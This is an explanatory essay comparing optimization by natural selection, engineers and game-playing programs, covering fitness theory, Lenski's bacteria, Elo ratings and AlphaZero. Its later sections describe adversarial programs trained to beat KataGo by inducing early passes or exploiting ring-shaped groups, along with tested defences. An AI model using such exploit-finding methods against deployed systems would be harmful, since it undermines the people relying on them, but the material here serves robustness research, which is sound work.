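Fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave, is the usual candidate for what natural selection optimizes. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which selection at any moment raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the inherited variance in fitness. Suppose half the microbes in a population leave 0.9 descendants each and the other half leave 1.1. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In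 the next generation the fitter type makes up 55 per cent of the population, so average fitness rises to 1.01.

The theorem describes only the direct effect of selection in an unchanged environment, and an individual's competitors are part of its environment. Average fitness therefore need not keep rising as fitter types spread, although the theorem seems to make it the target. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines a habitat with room for two million individuals, half of them an ancestral type and half a new type that is 70 per cent fitter. After one round of competition, there are about 1.26 million of the new type and 0.74 million of the old. Once the new type has taken over, each individual leaves one descendant on average, just as its ancestors did. Nobody believes that sharks multiplied far more slowly in the Triassic than they do now, as they would have if average fitness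 had kept rising.

Average fitness can even fall. The table gives invented seed counts for a tree that is short or tall, depending on its neighbours.

| | Among short trees | Among tall trees |
|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 100 seeds | 60 seeds |
| Tall tree | 120 seeds | 90 seeds |

A tall tree always does better than a short one in the same forest because it gets more of the light. Selection therefore turns a short forest into a tall one, and the average falls from 100 seeds per tree to 90 because every tree now spends energy on its trunk.

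The biologist Alan Grafen defends the idea that individuals, not populations, maximize fitness. Each tree in the example does the best it can for itself by growing tall. Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to prove a general link between changes in gene frequencies and the mathematics of an individual choosing its best option. Roughly, every individual is maximizing its fitness exactly when selection has nothing left to favour, even among possible new variants. Grafen uses inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives, so a worker bee that leaves no offspring can still fit the theory.

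The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *Fitness maximization* that work on the evolution of behaviour often assumes that selection maximizes fitness. Inheritance can prevent this. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. If people with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, those with one copy 1, and those with two copies 0.2, the gene settles at a frequency of one in nine, and only about 20 per cent of people have the fittest combination. Selection can't raise that share further, because parents with one copy each keep having children with none or two.

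Birch (2017) concludes that looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions, may be more promising. The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a similar view in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating selection itself as one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the models in which selection produces adaptation rest on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold.

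Natural selection also isn't a single process that can be scored. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses the plural because the evolution of foxes and the evolution of rabbits work against each other. A fair score therefore has to specify a population, an environment and a criterion, such as success in competition with the population's own ancestors. Within those limits, selection is quite easy to retarget. Breeders produced greyhounds and dachshunds from the same wolves by changing which animals mated. But they couldn't breed a dog with wheels, because they could only choose among the variations that arose.

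### How many bits selection can supply

Selection has more effect when more individuals fail to breed because of their traits. If a fraction f of the offspring survives to breed, and merit alone decides which ones, then:

bits of selection per generation = −log₂ f

This is 1 bit if half of them breed and 2 bits if a quarter do. When there are other causes of death too, the formula gives an upper limit. A cod may lay a million eggs, of which two on average grow up to breed. Selection would supply 18.9 bits if every death depended on merit, but most eggs die through bad luck, which adds no bits.

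In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura asked how much information natural selection puts into the genes. Suppose a gene variant spreads from one copy in 1,000 to the whole population. At the start, a randomly chosen copy had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being that variant, so the population has gained 10 bits. J. B. S. Haldane had already shown that the number of deaths needed doesn't depend on the strength of selection, since weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Kimura found that Haldane's measure of these deaths, the cost of selection, equals the information gained. If half the offspring breed each generation, gaining 10 bits takes at least ten generations.

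Richard Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) gave a similar limit. According to Hledík, Barton and Tkačik's *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), both accounts ignore chance and imply that a genome can't gain more bits than selection supplies.

The physicist David MacKay showed in 2003 that sex can raise the limit. Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, each either right or wrong, and 75 per cent are right on average. The number of right positions then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about 43. If the better half breeds, the parents have about 35 more right positions than the average. With sexual recombination, the offspring keep that gain, and reshuffling their parents' genes restores most of the variation, so selection can do nearly as well again. Without recombination, the descendants of a few good individuals soon take over,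 the variation runs out, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay's limits are about one bit per generation without recombination and roughly the square root of the genome's size with it. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that recombination speeds up the gain.

Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit. They compare what a population becomes with what it would have become if every individual had been equally likely to breed. This gives the default distribution a clear meaning, which it often lacks in other applications. Their limit is the bits of selection multiplied by the population size, N, or by 2N if selection acts on both parents. The N appears because producing N offspring involves N choices of a parent, and selection affects each one.

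| Account | Most a genome can gain in a generation if half the offspring breed |
|---|---|
| Kimura | 1 bit |
| Worden | 1 bit |
| MacKay, without recombination | About 1 bit |
| MacKay, with recombination | Around 100 bits for a genome of 10,000 positions |
| Hledík and colleagues | 1,000 bits for a population of 1,000, or 2,000 with selection on both parents |

The last limit is far above what strong selection on a single gene achieves. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a useful variant and only that individual breeds. Each of the 100 choices of a parent takes 6.6 bits of selection, so the limit is 664 bits. But all 100 choices carry the same information, so the population gains only 6.6 bits, as Kimura would have predicted. A population comes closer to the higher limit when selection acts weakly on each gene, and weak selection on many genes can add up to a large gain.

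### What stays in the genome

Bits of selection measure how strongly selection acts in each generation, while bits in the genome accumulate over generations and can decay. In a well-adapted population, selection might remove a quarter of the offspring every generation, which is 0.4 bits of selection, but only eliminate new harmful mutations, so the number of bits in the genome stays the same.

When selection fully determines a letter of DNA, which can be any of four, the genome holds 2 bits at that position. Selection often has a much weaker influence. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection raised the share of better variants from half to about two-thirds. That is only 0.088 bits per gene, but 88 bits over the whole genome, and maintaining it took just 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

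The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 could in theory gain a tenth of that in a million generations, with 0.03 bits of selection per generation. The older limit would allow only 30,000 bits in the same time. Hledík and colleagues doubt that the faster gain ever happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. How much information a given amount of selection can maintain remains an open problem.

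### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

These limits don't tell us how long a real population can keep improving. The best evidence comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations until the sugar runs out. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can later thaw old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

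Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of two competitors' growth rates when they share a flask. Earlier measurements over 50,000 generations fitted two formulas fairly well, where t is the number of generations:

hyperbolic: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both formulas start at 1, the ancestor's fitness, and rise more and more slowly. The hyperbolic formula has a ceiling of 1.70, and the power law has none. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested the formulas by running more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations.

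| | Rise in fitness from generation 40,000 to 60,000 |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic formula | 1.3% |
| Power law | 3.9% |
| Observed | 5.1% |

After 60,000 generations in a constant environment, the bacteria were still improving, and faster than either formula predicted. This doesn't prove they will improve forever. If the power law continued to hold, their fitness would reach twice their ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, nearly 120 years after the experiment began.

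*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces such a power law. Useful mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lines of bacteria with different useful mutations compete, so some of those mutations disappear.

Having twelve populations also allows reliability to be measured. Fitness rose in all nine that Lenski and colleagues tested, so selection is very reliable at raising fitness. But only one of the twelve evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical present in every flask. If feeding on citrate had been the goal, selection would have succeeded once in twelve attempts.

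A population can become fitter in competition without doing better in every respect. Kokko notes that the evolved bacteria produce fewer, larger cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, and warns against assuming that a fitter strain grows faster by itself. However, *Proteome partitioning constraints in long-term laboratory evolution* reports that one population's doubling rate rose along with its relative fitness over 40,000 generations. Both findings can be true because cells can divide faster and still end up fewer in number when the food is gone.

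The choice of fitness measure also affects which population ranks as fittest. Suppose one evolved strain doubles 7 times in a day while the ancestor doubles 5 times, and another doubles 5.7 times while the ancestor, sharing a flask with it, doubles only 3.8 times. The first strain leads by more doublings, 2 against 1.9, but the second has the higher ratio, 1.5 against 1.4. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed data from Lenski's experiment using both kinds of measure. Both showed the same long-term rise in fitness, but they ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every point in time and gave different populations as the fittest overall.

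### Uphill paths that are too long

Biologists often picture adaptation as climbing a landscape in which height represents fitness. A population that changes one gene at a time and only moves uphill may get stuck on a minor peak, or may take too long to reach even that.

Consider three genes, each with variants 0 and 1. The genotypes 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 have fitnesses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other three have a fitness of 0. A population at 000 differs from the peak at 110 in only two genes, but changing either of them alone is fatal. The only uphill path takes four steps: the third gene changes, then the second, then the first, and then the third changes back.

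Kaznatcheev (2013) proves in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that such detours can grow exponentially with the number of genes. In some landscapes, this is true of every uphill path from certain starting points, even though each gene's effect depends on only two others. If a path doubled in length with every additional gene, 30 genes would be enough for a billion steps. He also proves that no evolutionary process can reach a peak quickly in all such landscapes, even if it doesn't always go uphill. This second proof assumes that certain search problems have no fast method of solution, which is a standard but unproved assumption in computer science.

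He developed the idea in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares these hard landscapes to a maze and explains that they allow open-ended evolution, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving. That would fit the steady rise in the fitness of Lenski's bacteria. But the simpler model of competing lines and diminishing returns fits it too, so the experiment doesn't show that the bacteria are in a hard landscape.

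In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long evolution takes to find a DNA sequence with a new function. They found that in many fitness landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours progress over a broad region around the target. These results are theoretical and don't show how often living things face such landscapes.

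A designer could solve the three-gene problem by changing two genes at once, but foresight doesn't remove the difficulty in general. If no fast method exists for these search problems, engineers with computers don't have one either. Their advantage is that they can often choose a different design whose parts interact less.

### Foresight and interdependent parts

Yudkowsky argues that selection is slow enough for us to calculate how slow. He gives two standard formulas for a new variant whose carriers have 1 + s times as many children as others, in a population of N:

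generations to spread through the population = 2 ln(N) / s

chance of spreading at all = 2s

A 3 per cent advantage is large for a mutation. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with this advantage dies out 94 per cent of the time, and when it survives it takes about 768 generations to spread. In a population of a million, a particular such mutation might occur once in 100 generations, so it would take about 1,700 generations on average for one that spreads to occur.

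Parts that depend on each other make this worse. If variant B helps only individuals that also have variant A, selection can hardly favour B until A is common. Two particular mutations could occur together by chance, but if each has a probability of one in 100 million, this happens once in 10^16 births, or once in ten billion generations for a population of a million. The wait is much shorter if the first mutation is harmless and stays in the population for a while, but each addition generally has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears.

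A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's ability to make one part in anticipation of another, change several parts together, learn from a single test and decide which changes are worth trying. People can also copy each other. A programmer can post code online for others to use, whereas foxes get no benefit when snakes evolve a better venom.

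The difference in speed depends on which limit we use for selection. Suppose that one in 16 possible versions of each part would work, so choosing all hundred parts takes 400 bits of selection. At 0.03 bits per generation, Kimura's limit implies at least 13,000 generations. Hledík and colleagues calculate a limit of 600 bits per generation for a population of 10,000, so 400 bits could in theory take less than one generation. Neither figure allows for interdependence, which is the main reason to expect the programmer to outperform selection. If the hundred parts are useless separately, selection has nothing to favour along the way.

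One reply is that selection has also improved the ways in which organisms vary. Sex brings useful variants together, and gene duplication leaves a spare copy that can change while the original keeps working. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* compares the origin of complex cells to the point where a search method switches to another type of solution and large problems become easier. That is an analogy, but Lenski's bacteria provide some direct evidence. Three of the nine populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and between generations 40,000 and 60,000 their fitness rose by 5.9 per cent on average, compared with 4.7 per cent for the other six. However, the two groups overlapped considerably, and a higher mutation rate produces more variation without making each mutation more likely to be useful.

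Selection also works in parallel. A population of a million tests a million combinations of genes in each generation, and each test covers digestion, movement, immunity and everything else that affects survival. Engineers usually have to divide such a problem into parts and may miss how the parts affect each other. But each of selection's tests returns very little information. An animal's early death doesn't show which of its thousands of genes was at fault, whereas an engineer can take a broken machine apart and find the part that failed.

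Readers of Yudkowsky's post added that trial and error can work better when tests are easy to run and nobody understands the problem well. Engineers already use genetic algorithms, programs that improve designs through mutation and selection. Yudkowsky accepted that these can match people at adjusting one continuous shape to meet dozens of criteria, but said they fail at designing anything much larger than a short program. This fits the rest of the comparison, in which selection is good at accumulating small improvements but weak when nothing works until many parts are in place.

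### Turning sunlight into fuel

Plants and solar panels can be compared by measurement because both capture energy from sunlight. But a plant stores the energy in its tissues, while a panel produces electricity that someone has to use at once or store. In *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, Robert Blankenship and colleagues (2011) therefore added equipment that uses the panel's electricity to split water and make hydrogen, so that both systems turn sunlight into fuel.

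Over a year, the panel and its equipment store about 10 per cent of the sunlight as fuel, while a typical crop stores about 1 per cent. Over short periods in ideal conditions, photosynthesis comes within a factor of two or three of the panel. Plants do worse partly because their two light-absorbing systems compete for much the same colours of light, whereas engineers can combine solar cells that absorb different colours.

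Plants also aren't selected to store as much energy as possible per square metre. They have to make seeds, fight off insects and survive dry weeks. A leaf that absorbs more light than it can use wastes energy, but it also shades competing plants. The panel's designers had a narrower target, which is also the measure we are using to compare the two systems.

The winner changes if self-repair and self-reproduction count. Suppose someone leaves one square metre of each system on an empty, fertile island, where the panel and its equipment run perfectly without maintenance and the plants double their area every year.

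| Years | Total energy stored by the panel | Total energy stored by the plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 kWh | 15 kWh |
| 5 | 750 kWh | 465 kWh |
| 6 | 900 kWh | 945 kWh |
| 10 | 1,500 kWh | 15,345 kWh |

The plants overtake the panel in the sixth year, despite being a tenth as efficient. In reality, the panel would do worse than this because nobody would repair it, and the plants would also lose some of their stored energy as they decayed. The panel is still the better choice for someone who wants fuel from a small roof.

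Drawing the boundary around a whole industry changes the result again. Technicians repair panels, and mines and factories produce new ones, so the industry does maintain and copy its products. It also needs a lot of equipment and many workers, who eat food that plants made from sunlight.

### Which human is being measured

When people compare "humans" with natural selection, they may mean one person, a person with tools or a civilization, and each relies on different earlier work. Selection in Lenski's bacteria also relied on earlier work, since they started with a genome that had already been evolving for billions of years.

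| What we measure | What it can produce | Earlier work it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One person without tools | A shelter or a spear | An evolved brain and skills learned from others |
| A person with tools | A program with a hundred parts | All of that, plus the computer and other people's code |
| A civilization | Solar panels and nuclear power plants | Evolved brains, crops and soil |
| One population of bacteria | The ability to feed on citrate | An ancestor with thousands of working genes |
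| All living things | Butterflies and human brains | None by any earlier designer |

Comparing a modern programmer with one gene spreading through one population credits the programmer with other people's work and leaves out most of what selection has done. It would be fairer to compare civilization with all living things. Yudkowsky dates the serious accumulation of human knowledge to about four centuries ago, whereas life has had almost four billion years. Civilization has been far faster, but neither has outdone the other in everything. People have built rockets and transistors, which selection never did, and selection has produced only three known kinds of freely rotating wheel, at least two of them molecular. But nobody has built a butterfly-sized machine that can copy itself.

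One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if a snake gets no credit for evolving its rattle, an engineer should get little for her brain. Another replied that the engineer can still earn credit for using her brain well. If the builder of a chess program deserves credit for the program's wins, some of the credit for everything engineers make should go to natural selection. But people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone made a solar panel, so evolved brains alone can't explain why solar panels exist now.

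## Game-playing programs: great strength in a narrow domain

Natural selection is hard to score partly because someone has to decide what counts as success. The rules of chess and Go define a win and stay the same from one game to the next, and an experimenter can run the same match thousands of times. Each player also tries to stop the other, which provides the disturbances needed to test robustness.

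The result still depends on the opponent. A program that wins 90 per cent of its games may be very strong, or it may have played only beginners. We need a rating system to compare players who faced different opponents.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual system for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score when they meet, with a win counting as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

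expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−1) = 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 per cent of the points.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, such as 20, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player rated 2,400 who beats one rated 2,800 scores 1 against an expected score of 0.09 and gains 18 points.

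Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. This makes ratings hard to compare between groups that rarely play each other. Suppose a grandmaster has 2,800 points on a list of human players, and a chess engine has 3,600 on a list of engines. The engine's lead isn't necessarily 800 points, because each list has its own arbitrary starting point. A match between the two could link the lists, but it would have to be very long, because the grandmaster would score only one point in 100 games if the engine's lead were 800 points, and one in 1,000 if it were 1,200.

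Draws also keep rating gaps small, even when one program never loses. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, so draws become more common as players improve. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). That is 64 per cent of the available points, or a lead of only 100 rating points. An engine that won 2 games and drew 98 would lead by just 7. To get more decisive results, organizers of engine tournaments often start games from openings that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. The rating gap then depends partly on which openings they choose.

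Sometimes the rating scale has a natural zero. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set its rating to zero. A rating of −50 in this study therefore means 50 points below perfect play, a distance that chess ratings can't measure.

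### Rating moves instead of results

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, rates players by their moves. A strong engine first estimates the value of every legal move in each position a player faced. Regan then fits a model in which worse moves are less likely. The model has one setting for how well the player notices small differences in value and another for how often the player makes large mistakes. He converts these settings into an Elo rating by comparing them with the settings for players of known strength. Regan's model resembles the one MacDermott and colleagues fit to the mouse's choices.

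A simpler method is to average the value a player's moves lose. In chess the unit is usually the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. If the best move is worth 50 centipawns and the player chooses one worth 30, the loss is 20. But a player can get a good average by reaching positions in which almost any move will do. Regan's model takes the alternatives into account, so a good move counts for more when there were many tempting bad ones.

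Both methods get much more information from a game than its result provides. Nine tournament games yield nine results but several hundred moves. The methods can also compare players who lived a century apart, since the same engine can evaluate both players' moves.

The drawback is that the judge has to be better than the players, and has to be right about the kind of position they reached. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a case with a perfect judge, a complete database for the board game Awari. Romein and Bal used it to check two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect, and found that they chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. These errors had not been apparent from the programs' results against other imperfect players.

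### Deep Blue outside chess

Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. That score would correspond to a rating lead of about 58 Elo points, but six games are far too few to establish a lead. Deep Blue is the standard example of a system that is highly effective in one domain and almost useless in any other.

The claim is correct for the machine as it stood, which could do nothing outside chess. For example, it couldn't play Go even badly, because there was no way to give it a Go position.

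Within chess, the program was more flexible. It could continue from any legal position, including ones that no earlier player had reached. Reversing a sign in its evaluation of positions would also have changed its goal from winning to losing.

Deep Blue's search method applies to a wider range of games than the machine itself. The method looks ahead through possible moves and replies, skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. Programs for checkers and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, use the same kind of search with different rules and a different way of evaluating positions. Adapting Deep Blue itself to shogi would have been much harder, because its designers had built chess knowledge into special chips.

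### One training method, several games

AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions through training. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays games against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

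DeepMind ran this process separately for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings each time. AlphaZero was unbeaten in its match against Stockfish, lost 8 of 100 games to Elmo, a leading shogi program, and won most of its games against DeepMind's earlier Go program.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, needs less information about the game than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move. MuZero's network learns to predict the consequences of each move that matter for planning, so its search can run without the rules. It matched AlphaZero's level in the three board games and also did very well on 57 Atari video games, but each game still had its own trained network.

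The table compares the trained players with the methods that produced them.

| What we compare | What it can play | What one more game would require |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | A new program and new chips |
| One trained AlphaZero network | One game | A new network |
| AlphaZero's training method | Chess, shogi, Go and similar games | The rules, a way to represent the board, and training |
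| MuZero's training method | The same games and many video games | Access to the game, and training |

A trained AlphaZero chess player is about as narrow as Deep Blue, but its training method is more flexible. The method is highly retargetable when measured by the length of the new instructions, since the rules of a board game take at most a few pages, but less so when measured by computation. By 2022, training KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in a similar way, had used computation that would take one powerful graphics chip more than 15,000 days, or about 41 years (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

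AlphaZero's version of the method needs a game with two opposing players, no hidden information and an exact simulator that can run millions of practice games. Its strong performance on problems with this structure is consistent with the no free lunch theorem.

One trained network can play several games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2024 model by Schultz and colleagues that does this. Greater range can still reduce strength somewhat, even within a single game. KataGo's main networks can play on boards of different sizes, but KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a version that is much stronger than them on the small 9 × 9 board after several months of extra training on that size.

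### What more computation buys

A game-playing program can use computation during training or during the search before each move. Published studies report unusually regular figures for both.

Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and rated those versions using about 700 million games. Early in training, a network played no better than random. Then each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the network approached perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by 7, so perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took about 49 times as much as on a 7 × 7 board.

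At this rate, doubling the computation adds about 150 points, enough to win 70 per cent of games against the weaker version. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it with a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Drawing random numbers is a blind search, so it is surprising that trained Hex players gain much the same advantage from doubling their computation. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence unless other games show it too.

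*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of training computation when the network was the best size for that amount of computation. When computation was unlimited, ratings rose with the logarithm of the network's size. The rates of improvement were similar in both games, even though the games differ in length and in the number of moves available.

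*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that these results are power laws if each player's strength is expressed as a number γ, such that A beats B with probability γ_A ÷ (γ_A + γ_B). A lead of 400 Elo points then means ten times the strength, so Jones's gain of 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation means that strength grows as computation to the power 1.25.

Search can replace training at a fairly steady rate. Among Jones's Hex players, one trained ten times as much needed only about one-fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength, until there was no search left to remove. Because training is done in advance, the extra training reduces total computation only if the program plays enough moves.

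Programs also differ in how much they improve with more thinking time. In the 2017 study, AlphaZero improved more than Stockfish or Elmo as thinking time increased from 40 milliseconds per move. A comparison at a single time limit would not have shown this difference.

Better methods can make up for slow hardware. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second on its special chips. Stockfish's developers claim that version 18, released in 2026, exceeds 500 million on the best machines. They also claim that it is stronger than any human even when it runs on old or cheap machines, where it examines far fewer positions.

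### KataGo against the best human player

In July 2026, KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Some analysts had suggested beforehand that a human might need six stones. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

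A handicap avoids the problem of separate rating lists because it measures the gap directly in stones or points. The result suggests KataGo's lead over the best human is smaller than many people thought, but three games are weak evidence. A player with a 30 per cent chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 22 per cent of the time. Shin said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

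Shin's estimated chance of winning the first game briefly exceeded 99 per cent before he made a critical error, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Go programs learn to make such estimates mainly from their own games. The estimates are better at predicting how a program would finish the game than how a tired human would.

Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. That is true for people who try to win by playing Go well, but some much weaker players have beaten KataGo without a handicap.

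### Weak players that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. One of them won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was then behind under the computer rules it was using. Two people would normally have agreed to remove its opponent's stranded stones before scoring, and KataGo would have won, so even in Go the agreed goal depends on which version of the rules is in force.

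The other program wins by capturing large groups of KataGo's stones that form a ring, whose safety KataGo misjudges, so its wins don't depend on a scoring rule. It won more than 99 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It won 97 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The program still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many.

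Yet the program that beats KataGo plays Go badly and has lost to an amateur. Elo ratings can't describe this kind of cycle. Suppose KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the program, and the program beats KataGo, each in 97 per cent of games. If all three pairs play the same number of games, each player scores 50 per cent, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then wrongly predict an even contest in every pair. Researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

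Exploitability describes the weakness better. It is how much more the best possible opponent would score against a program than perfect play guarantees. In Go, perfect play guarantees 50 per cent if the players alternate who goes first. If an opponent wins 97 per cent of games, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. The exact figure is unknown because Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate the best opponent. For the same reason, failing to find a serious weakness doesn't prove that a program has none.

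A comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests why training didn't remove the problem. A network that judges a group of stones by passing information between neighbouring points could count the same free points repeatedly when the group forms a ring. Handling large rings correctly would probably need a more complex method and more of the network's capacity. Such rings are so rare in KataGo's practice games that learning to handle them would hardly improve its results.

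### Defences and new opponents

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to find out whether the weakness could be removed. They proposed three standards for a robust program:

- It doesn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid.
- Training an opponent that beats it takes a large amount of computation.
- It can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching for longer.

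Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds, in which an opponent looked for weaknesses and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program around a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly, in case KataGo's original design caused the weaknesses.

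| Defence | Losses to opponents known beforehand | Losses to a newly trained opponent at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | None to the original opponent | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% to the original opponent, at 512 visits | 78% |

None of the defences met the first standard. Most of the reliable new opponents still won by capturing ring-shaped groups, though the rings differed in size or in what was inside them. A person sees these as minor variations and defends against them all in much the same way.

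The defences did help. After the nine rounds, one new opponent won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. More search had protected the undefended version far less.

Whether attack or defence takes less computation depends on what we count. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games took less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program, but most of the defended program's computation went into learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if someone can produce the attacks with less computation.

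Ju and colleagues report better results from mixing transformer layers with KataGo's usual layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, their mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. It also won 61 per cent of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. They had trained both networks on human games, so the mixed one hadn't simply memorized the attack. However, all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against an existing attack, so a stronger test would be to train a new opponent against the mixed network.

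### Average and worst case

David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The two can differ greatly because a rare failure barely changes an average. Suppose a weakness comes up by chance in one game in 10,000, and the program always loses that game. Against equal opponents, its score falls from 50 to 49.995 per cent, or about 0.03 Elo points, which is too small a change to show up in an ordinary rating list. But an opponent who knows how to trigger the weakness can use it to win nearly every game.

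Whether average or worst-case strength matters more depends on who chooses the situations. KataGo's average strength is a good guide for someone reviewing their own games, where large rings are rare, but someone betting on it against all comers needs to know its worst case. Training can raise the average while leaving the worst case almost unchanged, as it did over KataGo's many years of practice.

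A person who loses a large group in this way will probably watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. The comparison with people is arguably unfair, though, because Wang and colleagues tested KataGo over thousands of games without it learning from them, which nobody could do with a human champion. Perhaps people have similar weaknesses that no one has had the chance to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing programs that keep learning while opponents look for their weaknesses.

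## Language-model agents: a wide range of tasks and uneven reliability

AlphaZero must be retrained before it can play another game, while a language model needs only a new instruction. A user can ask the same trained network to fix a program, summarize a contract and plan a trip. The instruction is part of the model's input, and training has made the output depend on it.

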